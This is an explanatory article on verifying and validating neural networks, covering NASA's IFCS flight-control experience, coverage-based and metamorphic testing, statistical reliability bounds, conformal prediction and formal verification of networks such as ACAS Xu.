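# Verification and validation of neural networks: unit tests, stability margins, performance bounds and their limits

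## Verification, validation, and the unit and integration levels

Verification and validation of neural networks is the work of showing that a system containing a trained network does what its specification requires and what its users need. It matters most where a wrong output has physical effects, as in an aircraft's flight control computer or a car's emergency braking. Engineers have established methods for ordinary software and classical controllers. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, test the pieces, and calculate how far a control loop is from instability. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so much of the evidence these methods provide becomes meaningless or hard to obtain. Researchers have developed substitutes, including new kinds of test, mathematical proofs about a network's outputs, certified stability margins, and guaranteed limits on error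 or cost.

### The network as a fixed function

Once training has ended, a neural network is a function. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and the same input gives the same output every time. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. With inputs $x_k$ and a single intermediate or "hidden" layer, the whole network is

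$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}x_k + b_j\Big), \qquad y_i = \sum_j v_{ij}h_j + c_i$$

where $f$ is the activation function, $w$ and $v$ are weights, and $b$ and $c$ are biases. Larger networks repeat the first step several times. Older control networks mostly used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Many later ones use the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so that the network as a whole consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. A network is feed-forward if no output returns to an earlier layer, and its result then depends on the present inputs alone. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones on a set of examples.

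Such a function can serve as a classifier, which returns a score for each of several categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The system then acts on the highest score. It can also serve as a controller, which turns measurements into commands for motors, valves or control surfaces, or it can estimate a quantity that another program needs.

The process under control, or its mathematical model, is the plant. Plant and controller form a closed loop when each one's output feeds the other. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe the conventional arrangement, in which a set of linear equations models the plant:

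$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du$$

Here $x$ is the plant's state, $u$ the commands and $y$ the measurements. The controller compares the desired state with the measured one and computes $u$ from the error, typically as a sum of the error, its integral and its rate of change, each weighted by a gain. Gains that are too high make the controller over-correct repeatedly, so the commands oscillate wildly, while gains that are too low make the response sluggish and can even make it unstable. The right gains depend on the plant, so we can't call a controller stable without saying what it controls. In a loop, a wrong command also affects the controller's next input, because it changes the plant's state.

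### A network in a flight controller

In 1999 NASA flew a network in such a loop on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project. The long-term aim was a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The control law required the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which are aerodynamic coefficients. One, for instance, measures how strongly the moment that pitches the nose up or down changes with the angle of attack. A simulation stores these values in many tables. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, explains that the pre-trained network replaced these tables and needed relatively little memory, so the flight controller had access to the aircraft's entire aerodynamic database. The controller then used the coefficients to recompute its feedback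 gains during flight.

*Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes how engineers introduced the network gradually. The network first ran on real flight data, with its outputs going only to recording instruments. Later it supplied the coefficients to the working controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional mode.

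The unit level, in this case, is the network on its own. An engineer enters Mach 0.2, an angle of attack of −4 degrees and a sideslip of 5 degrees, and checks whether the output coefficient is close to the tabulated 0.00093. The integration level is the network connected to the sensors, control law, actuators and aircraft. A test there might measure how the nose responds when the pilot pulls the stick.

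Verification checks a component or system against its written specification, and validation checks that the specification and the finished system serve the intended use. The usual slogans for these, given in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), are "build the product right" for verification and "build the right product" for validation. Either can happen at the unit or the integration level. Comparing one coefficient with a written error limit is verification of a unit, and comparing the whole loop with a military stability specification is verification of an integrated system. Validation begins with checking whether those limits, and the data behind them, describe the aircraft that will fly.

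IFCS provided an unplanned example. According to Williams-Hayes, the project had trained the network on aerodynamic data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but by then the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the 1999 flights. Flight International quoted NASA as saying that the system worked extremely well overall but "overshot a bit" in pitch, and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the network unchanged to see whether a separate estimation algorithm could find the error from flight data. The algorithm found it in flights in 2003. Two automated manoeuvres gave nearly identical corrections, 0.0025 and 0.0024, to the coefficient that relates pitching moment to angle of attack, a change of more than 50 percent from the network's value.

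NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) nevertheless listed "correct online stability data" among the things the 1999 flights had demonstrated. The data were correct only in that the network reproduced its training data. Comparing the network's output with the training data, however thoroughly, could not have shown that the training data belonged to a different configuration of the aircraft.

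### What ordinary software practice relies on

Conventional assurance depends heavily on people being able to read the program. Jacklin and colleagues give the example of airliner logic that warns the pilot when the flaps or landing gear are in the wrong position for the flight condition. A reviewer can trace the written requirement for that warning to the lines that implement it and read the condition that triggers it. A tester can make that condition true and then false. Because the routine has only one function, a programmer can fix and retest it without reopening the rest of the program.

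The program that evaluates a neural network has all these properties, since it only multiplies, adds and looks up an activation function. But it would run equally well with useless weights. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which an optimisation algorithm adjusted to reduce an error over a whole data set, so no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. In explaining why training can be slow, Mackall and colleagues note that with S-shaped activation functions, changing one weight may alter the network's response over the entire input space. A ReLU unit is a little more local because it outputs zero on one side of a boundary, but changing it still affects everything on the other side. An engineer who finds a bad output in one corner of the flight envelope therefore can't fix that corner and assume the rest is unchanged.

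NASA recovered some of the lost structure by dividing the job among sub-networks. The sample requirements in the 2002 guidance describe separate sub-networks for different coefficients, each with three to five inputs, so that a tester can trace a bad coefficient to a particular sub-network and its training data. Mackall and colleagues say that modular code turns the network from a black box into a white box, whose internal workings a tester can examine. That seems too generous, because a tester can inspect the code but the reasons for the weights' values are as obscure as before. In practice, testers rely on the training data for much of what readable logic provides in other software, and they trace a requirement to a data set and then to measured errors.

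### NASA's 2002 guidance

NASA's Dryden and Ames research centres jointly produced the 2002 guidance by Mackall and colleagues, an early and unusually concrete statement of the problem. Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, had already proposed a verification and validation approach for a neural flight controller. In an appendix to the 2002 guidance, Johann Schumann of NASA Ames writes that no standard methods existed even for networks that stop learning before deployment.

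Mackall and colleagues treat those pre-trained networks separately from online-learning networks, whose weights continue to change in flight. When the weights are frozen, a tester can work out the expected output within an error margin and compare it with the actual output. An online-learning network may compute a different function by the end of a flight, and the guidance leaves most of the problems with such networks to further research. Jacklin and colleagues point out that learning software behaves deterministically if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs. The main difficulty is that its starting conditions will vary, because a pilot may engage it, or a computer may restart, at any point in a flight. Engineers would therefore have to show that learning converges within seconds from any starting conditions, and that the learning process is itself stable.

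For a pre-trained network, most of the new work comes at the design stage. The designers train on increasingly complex data until the error is small with as few weights as possible, then freeze the weights and measure the minimum, maximum and average error on separate test data. They also check that outputs stay within permitted ranges, that the output has no sudden jumps between data points, and that training stopped for a good reason. Schumann describes a case in which training was declared successful after 100 iterations only because the target outputs were so small that the total squared error fell below the software's default threshold of 0.001. The guidance prints fifteen sample rows of training data for one coefficient, and a network that returned zero for all fifteen would have a total squared error of about 0.0002, which is also below that threshold.

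In the printed data, the training rows use sideslip angles of 0, 2, 5, 7.5 degrees and higher, and the test rows use angles between these, such as 3.5 and 6.25 degrees. Where the two samples can be compared, the test values lie almost exactly halfway between the neighbouring training values. Such a test can reveal a network that behaves badly between data points, but it adds no information about the aircraft. A network trained on square-nozzle data would have passed a test built the same way from that data.

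In the guidance, code verification covers the software that evaluates the network but not its training, so traditional methods apply. Integration verification is mostly about interfaces. Quantities must arrive in the right units and scaling, and the algorithm that estimates coefficients from flight data must deliver them in a form that matches the network's. For a later, learning version of IFCS, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, used one set of inputs and expected outputs to test the design model, the generated C code and a simulation with flight hardware. The hardware results never matched exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carries 16-bit values where the model used 64 bits, so the engineers had to decide what difference was acceptable.

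Then comes validation, for which Mackall and colleagues list these activities:

- unit testing
- frequency response, with gain and phase margins that meet military specifications
- failure modes and effects
- sensitivity analysis of the flight control gains
- timing under the worst case
- use of memory and other system resources
- time to adapt, for online-learning networks only
- evaluation by pilots

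By the definitions above, several of these are verification. What matters more is which of them a network makes harder.

Timing and memory remain straightforward to check. A frozen feed-forward network performs the same sequence of operations for every input, although Schumann warns that library functions such as the sine can take longer for some arguments than for others. Evaluation by pilots is expensive, but it works much as it does for any new controller. Failure testing was already hard, because failures come in so many types and combinations. It is still manageable for the IFCS network, which has eight physical inputs that an engineer can bias or disconnect individually, but a camera image has no comparable short list of possible failures.

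Neural networks are difficult to unit test. Mackall and colleagues call for tests of boundary conditions, extreme inputs, and every path through the code. But a network's code has few paths, and covering them all reveals little about the function that the weights define. A tester also needs to know the correct output for each test input. For an aerodynamic coefficient, the tester can look it up in a table, at least at the tabulated points, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

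Gain and phase margins measure how far a loop's amplification or phase can change, one at a time, before the loop becomes unstable. According to Jacklin and colleagues, the methods for choosing stable gains in fixed controllers are well understood, given a mathematical model of the plant. IFCS could still use these methods because its network supplied coefficients that a conventional control law turned into gains. At any one flight condition, an engineer could hold those gains constant and analyse an ordinary linear loop. If a network replaces the control law itself, its effective gain changes with the state of the aircraft, so there is no single constant gain to use in the calculation.

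### Function, stability and performance

Together, these checks test whether the network computes the right function, whether the loop stays stable, and whether the system performs well enough. The sample requirements of 2002 cover all three. They limit the maximum error of a coefficient to about 15 percent of its range and the root-mean-square error to about 5 percent. They also require outputs accurate enough to keep the vehicle stable throughout the flight envelope, and acceptable flying qualities.

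Limiting a network's output error does not by itself guarantee stability, because the slope can still be badly wrong, and in a feedback loop the slope acts as the gain. Suppose a network is meant to reproduce a control law $g(x)$ and actually computes $g(x) + \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$. Its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, but its slope can be wrong by as much as $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output is off by at most 0.01, but the slope may be off by 100. The example is artificial, but Schumann warns that in practice high sensitivity to small input changes can easily lead to unstable, or at least rough, behaviour.

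With the nozzle error, one important coefficient was wrong by more than half, and the aircraft still flew. This is not so surprising given that the sample requirements prescribe a study in which engineers raise three primary coefficients by 100 percent, lower them by 50 percent, and confirm that flying qualities stay acceptable and the margins stay within limits. A robust control law can tolerate considerable error in the network's output, but such a study shows this only for the coefficients and conditions it includes.

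The error degraded the aircraft's performance. Engineers judge a piloted aircraft largely by its handling qualities, which pilots rate on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings from 1 to 3 correspond to Level 1, or satisfactory, handling. Williams-Hayes analysed a pitch manoeuvre flown with the faulty coefficients and predicted Level 2 handling. A simulation with the corrected coefficients moved the prediction to Level 1 and improved the estimated average rating by more than two points. Davidson and colleagues had reported that the 1999 flights achieved Level 1 handling, which is hard to reconcile with that analysis unless the two results concern different flight conditions.

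Performance is also the hardest of the three to specify. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who studied the later learning controller, observe that generally applicable numerical criteria for piloted aircraft are very difficult to obtain, because the pilot makes the final judgement, which varies with the type of aircraft and the phase of flight.

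## What tests of a single network can show

Testers of ordinary software judge a set of tests partly by its code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. But a neural network's code has so few paths that one input runs nearly all of it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly picked input gave 100 percent code coverage for most of the working networks they checked.

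### Neuron coverage

Their replacement counts neurons, the individual units of the network, instead of statements. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$. With $N$ as the set of all neurons, neuron coverage is

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The single input that ran all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons, so neuron coverage can at least distinguish a tiny test set from a large one.

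Pei and colleagues illustrate neuron coverage with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Random tests will rarely include a clown, whose red nose makes the network misclassify the picture as a car. But full neuron coverage doesn't require a clown either, because an ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a red car covers the red neuron.

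Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks with sets of 100 images. With outputs scaled from 0 to 1, average coverage was 85.6 percent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent at a threshold of 0.75. High coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron. Researchers responded with finer coverage criteria.

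| Criterion | What the tester counts | When it is covered |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's output range, as observed on the training data and cut into k parts | An output falls in that section |
| Boundary coverage | The regions above and below that range | An output falls outside the range on that side |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons | The neuron is among the k most active in its layer for some input |
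| Surprise coverage | Sections of a scale that measures how far the network's internal activity departs from its activity on training data | An input's departure falls in that section |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | Two inputs show one neuron switching the other |

Sign-sign coverage is adapted from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation certification standards require for the most critical flight software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low. Three tests are enough: gear up and low (warning), gear down and low (silence), and gear up and high (silence). The second and third tests each change only one condition from the first.

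*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) treats a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. To cover the pair, a tester needs two inputs between which the first neuron switches on or off, every other neuron in its layer stays on or stays off, and the second neuron switches. Three related criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value. This only loosely matches the testing of Boolean logic, where a condition that stays true has the same effect in both tests. A neuron that stays on can still go from 0.1 to 5, so any of the "unchanged" neurons may have caused the second neuron to switch.

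Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each also have a million pairs between them. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did measure MC/DC-style coverage along with the simpler criteria, on small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

### Does coverage predict faults?

The early evidence for coverage came from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gets them wrong. Adding such inputs to a test set raised its coverage, and researchers concluded that coverage was related to the ability to find faults.

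In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) noticed that adding adversarial images to the test sets had also doubled their size. They measured k-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent for 5,000 ordinary images from a standard collection. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83 percent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50 percent, so the increase was not evidence of more faults.

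A year earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the reported successes came from the search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. For criteria that divide the space of neuron outputs into small cells, they found adversarial examples throughout the cells, but natural inputs were very sparse. In their experiments with natural inputs, the number of misclassified inputs in a test set did not correlate with its coverage. The paper was short and its experiments were preliminary, but larger studies mostly supported it.

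Chen and colleagues built 500 test sets of a fixed size for each of nine pairs of dataset and network, covering images, speech and steering. Each test set had a random mix of natural and adversarial inputs. The five criteria that count neurons or their output ranges generally correlated weakly at best with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. One form of surprise coverage correlated at least moderately with that share for more than half of the pairs.

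Harel-Canada and colleagues went further and tested whether coverage is a good target by raising it deliberately. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples, added a term that rewards evenly spread neuron activity, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Higher coverage did not reliably expose more defects. Of 64 correlations between the two, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. The images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose. In one set of handwritten digits, drawn equally from all ten classes, coverage rose by about 40 percent and the network classified 45 percent of the images as the digit 8.

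The study shows that maximising coverage is a poor way to find defects, but I would not read the negative correlations as proof that coverage does harm. A "defect" in this study is a successful attack, and the added term competes with the attack for the same small alteration of the image. Average attack success fell from 65 percent without the term to 35 percent at its strongest setting, which may reflect that competition more than anything about coverage.

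For an engineer, natural inputs matter more than attacks. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested five networks on natural images from four datasets. They grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, since a hundred errors on nearly identical pictures probably have one cause. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults, but the diversity of the test images did. To measure diversity without using the network under test, they described each image by a vector of features from a separate, pre-trained network and computed the volume that the vectors span, which is larger when the images differ more.

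Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing new criteria. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to refute the finding on natural inputs, but it does so by comparing which combinations of values occur in one dataset and not in another. It concedes that the criticism may hold for the earlier neuron criteria. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) replaced thresholds with a measure of how widely the neurons' outputs vary together, and reported that it outperformed the older criteria.

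Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more inputs with +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only the inputs that raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

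*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, examined language models and found that inputs that cause errors add only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them, though the paper reports the gain as 4.56 percent in one place and 3.35 percent in another. Coverage tracked simple diversity in most configurations, and it seems testers should expect little more from it.

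A better coverage formula may not help much. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) observes that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. Neurons respond to features that were useful in training, so a feature absent from the training data may have no neuron for a test to cover.

### When nobody knows the right answer

An input is useful as a test only if the tester can judge the output. Software engineers call the source of the right answer, such as the table of aerodynamic coefficients, a test oracle. For images, the oracle is usually a person who labels them, which is slow and expensive. Sometimes a person can't provide the label. For example, Pei and colleagues note that even a security specialist may have to run a program file to find out whether it is malicious.

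They got round this by comparing several networks built for the same task. Their program changes an unlabelled image step by step, following the slope of the networks' outputs, to increase both neuron coverage and disagreement between the networks. If one steering network turns left where the others turn right, at least one is wrong, and this can be detected without labelling the image. Across 15 networks, the method found thousands of errors, at about one per second on a laptop. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the networks are right, because networks with similar training data are likely to share mistakes.

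Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester doesn't know the right output for an input $x$, but does know how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way. In the simplest case the output should stay the same, so that for a transformation $T$ and a tolerance $\delta$

$$|f(T(x)) - f(x)| \le \delta$$

One error reported in *DeepXplore* fits this pattern. A steering network correctly turned left on one road image, but on a slightly darker version it turned right, into the guardrail. A tester can see that something is wrong without a labelled steering angle. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools built on the method. DeepTest shifts, rotates and otherwise transforms road images, and DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow. A test can also require the output to change. The steering angle should change sign when the road image is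 mirrored, and the side force on a symmetric aircraft should change sign when the sideslip does.

If a relation is violated, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Satisfying the relation shows only that the outputs are consistent. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead passes the mirror test and every test in which the output should stay the same. The tester also has to be right that the transformation preserves the correct answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many driving images from DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned completely white but still carried their original steering angles. Allowing only small changes avoids such cases but also excludes most of the weather a car will meet. The engineer also sets the tolerance $\delta$ by judging one image at a time, although small errors in the same direction can accumulate in a control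 loop.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the tester does have an oracle, and the network makes no mistakes in $n$ trials. How bad could it still be? If each trial independently draws an input from the conditions of use, and the network fails with probability $p$ on each, then the probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

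$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation follows from $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ for small $p$ and $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. One failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. The 95 percent confidence level means that a network worse than the bound would pass such a test less than one time in twenty, but the probability that this particular network is worse depends on what we believed about it beforehand.

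The rule applies whatever the network's size or internal workings, which is a great advantage over most of the alternatives. But it requires test cases drawn at random from the conditions of use. The test points in NASA's 2002 guidance lay halfway between training points, and a hundred tests without a failure on such a grid don't give a 3 percent bound on the failure rate in flight. The meaning of the bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Testing 30,000 images without a failure gives a bound of one failure in 10,000 images, but a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 10,000 in less than six minutes. Successive images are also nearly identical, so a long recording contains far fewer independent trials than images, and failures occur in runs.

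### One failure in a billion hours

For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is no more than one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This probability falls to 0.05 at $T \approx 3/\lambda$, which for $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 340 years.

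Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about ordinary flight software. They also argued that running redundant programs doesn't avoid the problem. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, if their failures were independent. But showing that they are independent requires measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes the same billion-hour experiment. Independence is an especially poor assumption for networks trained on the same data.

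The numbers for cars are smaller but still discouraging. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The test would also reject most cars that are safe enough to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. Even a car ten times safer would fail about one time in four.

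Serious replies to this argument greatly reduce the number of hours, but each relies on an assumption that needs justification.

Simulation is the most obvious way to accumulate enough test hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out some combination of glare and sensor fault that occurs once in ten million hours, and the network fails on it, the real failure rate is a hundred times the target even if no failures occur in simulation.

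Rare-event sampling spends the trials where failures are likely. Suppose engineers know that a network can fail only in a condition that arises in one hour out of a million. They can then test in that condition alone, and 3,000 clean one-hour trials bound the failure rate there at one in a thousand. Multiplying by one in a million gives the target of one in a billion, with a million times fewer trials. More generally, the tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ in which dangerous cases are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by how much rarer the input is in actual use, where the distribution is $p$:

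$$\hat P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The method is sound, and it is probably the best option available for systems whose dangerous conditions are well understood. The difficulty with a network is the assumption that failures occur only in those conditions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples almost everywhere they looked, and the darker road image was not an extreme condition. If failures also occur in the 999,999 ordinary hours, the 3,000 trials provide no information about them.

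We have reason to expect a carefully built system to fail rarely even before we test it, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. If the prior evidence is equivalent to $T_0$ failure-free hours (formally, an exponential prior on $\lambda$ with mean $1/T_0$), then after $T$ further failure-free hours the 95 percent bound is $3/(T_0+T)$. To reach a bound of one failure per billion hours with a test of 100,000 hours, which is a large test, the prior evidence would have to be equivalent to about 2,999,900,000 hours. The test therefore contributes almost nothing, and the case depends on whatever justified the prior. For conventional software, that might be a proof or a long record of similar products. A proof for a network would have to cover every input in a region, and in *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe tools that can do this for small regions around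 individual inputs.

### Conformal prediction

A failure rate is a single number for the whole test. Conformal prediction instead gives each output a margin of error, and does so for any network whatever. The engineer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training and computes for each a score that measures how wrong the network was. For a coefficient the score could be the absolute error $|y-f(x)|$. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

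$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin $\hat q$. For a new input, the prediction is the interval $f(x)\pm\hat q$. With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is the 950th smallest error. For a classifier the prediction is a set of labels, namely all those whose score would not exceed $\hat q$, so an unclear image might come back as "pedestrian or cyclist".

The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same source as the other $n$, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the result holds even for a bad one, though its margins will be wide.

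This probability is an average over inputs. Suppose 90 percent of the images are from daytime and 10 percent from night. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 98 percent of day images and only 68 percent of night images, they contain it for 95 percent overall. The guarantee then holds, but it does little to protect a pedestrian at night. An engineer can calibrate day and night separately so that the guarantee holds for each, but this works only for groups that somebody thought of and collected enough labelled examples for.

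The probability is also an average over the examples set aside. With 99 examples and a target of 90 percent, the long-run figure varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More examples reduce this variation, but very small error rates require an impractical number of them. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion and there are fewer than about a billion examples, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the only valid margin is infinite.

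### When the operating data differ

All these calculations assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a network fails on every image of a wet road at night and on no others, and such images make up one in 10,000 of the distribution used for testing. A test of 3,000 images will most likely contain none of them (the probability is 74 percent), and the resulting bound of 0.1 percent is correct, since the true failure rate is 0.01 percent. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a country where 5 percent of the images are like that, the failure rate rises to 5 percent, fifty times the bound, although the network hasn't changed. The conformal guarantee fails in the same way. In the earlier example, if half of the images are from night instead of a tenth, the prediction sets are right 83 percent of the time instead of 95.

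If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can reweight the test results as in rare-event sampling. This works only for conditions that the test data contain. If the data include no images of snow, reweighting can't show how the network performs in snow.

A change in the correct output for each input is harder to notice. This happened in the F-15 because the aircraft had different nozzles. The Mach numbers and angles of attack in flight could all have been well inside the range of the training data, and comparing them with the test inputs would have shown nothing unusual.

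### Retraining on the test set

Engineers can use the failures they find to improve a network. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on the inputs their program had generated and improved accuracy by up to 3 percent. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that networks retrained on coverage-guided inputs became more robust against the method that had produced those inputs, but not against attacks that use the gradient of the network's error. Repeating only the original tests would not have revealed this limit.

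Retraining a network on its test inputs invalidates the statistical bounds. The 3/n rule requires that the network was fixed before anyone drew the inputs. A network that had memorised its 3,000 test images and was wrong about everything else would have no failures in 3,000 trials, but a true failure rate close to 100 percent. Similarly, conformal margins computed on training examples are too narrow, because errors on those examples are smaller than errors on new ones.

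In a milder version, the team never trains on the test images but uses them to choose among $m$ finished networks. Any of the $m$ might have passed by luck, so the bound has to allow for all of them and becomes $\ln(20m)/n$. For 1,000 candidates this is about $9.9/n$, a little over three times the ordinary bound, which many teams could accept.

Testing each version on fresh data avoids the memorising problem, but a network can still pass by luck. A network with a failure rate of $3/n$ has a 5 percent chance of passing all $n$ tests. If a team retrains after each failed attempt without lowering that rate, then tests again on new data, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The team therefore has to count the failed attempts too, or set a stricter limit for each new one.

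In road or flight testing, collecting new data means driving more miles or flying more hours. If a manufacturer retrains its network after 275 million miles without a failure, those miles are strong evidence about the old version. How much of that evidence applies to the new version depends on how much the network's behaviour changed, and the size of the change in the weights is a poor measure of that.

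## Proving properties of a single network

A proof about a trained network covers every input in a stated set, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. After engineers retrain the network, a computer can run the proof again without more test driving. But engineers have to define the set and the required output exactly, and the computation may not finish in a reasonable time.

### The verification query

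Such a proof answers a verification query. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a condition $P$ on the output, the query asks whether

$$f(x)\ \text{satisfies}\ P\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

If the answer is no, there is a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates the condition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A "yes" is much harder to check, because $X$ usually contains infinitely many inputs.

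For a classifier, the usual query is about robustness. Take an image $x_0$ that the network correctly places in class $c$, and allow every colour value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The property is that class $c$ keeps the highest score:

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x)\quad\text{for all } j\neq c \text{ and all } x \text{ with } |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for each } i$$

This is a metamorphic relation (a small change to the input should not change the output) that the verifier checks for every small change at once. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down ($\varepsilon = 1/255$), there are $3^{3072}$ possible images, more than $10^{1465}$, which is too many to test one by one.

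The best-known control example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which small networks replace a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU neurons and covers a different combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

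In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks. One covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost head-on), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

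This query covers a whole region of flight conditions, while the robustness query covers only inputs near one image. Engineers can write it because the five inputs have physical meanings. The pixels of a camera image have no such meanings, so proofs about images mostly stay close to labelled examples. Even the ACAS Xu property concerns only a single advisory. Determining whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires analysing the closed loop.

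### Why the problem is hard

For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear program settles the query quickly. But a network with 300 neurons could have $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, about $2\times 10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

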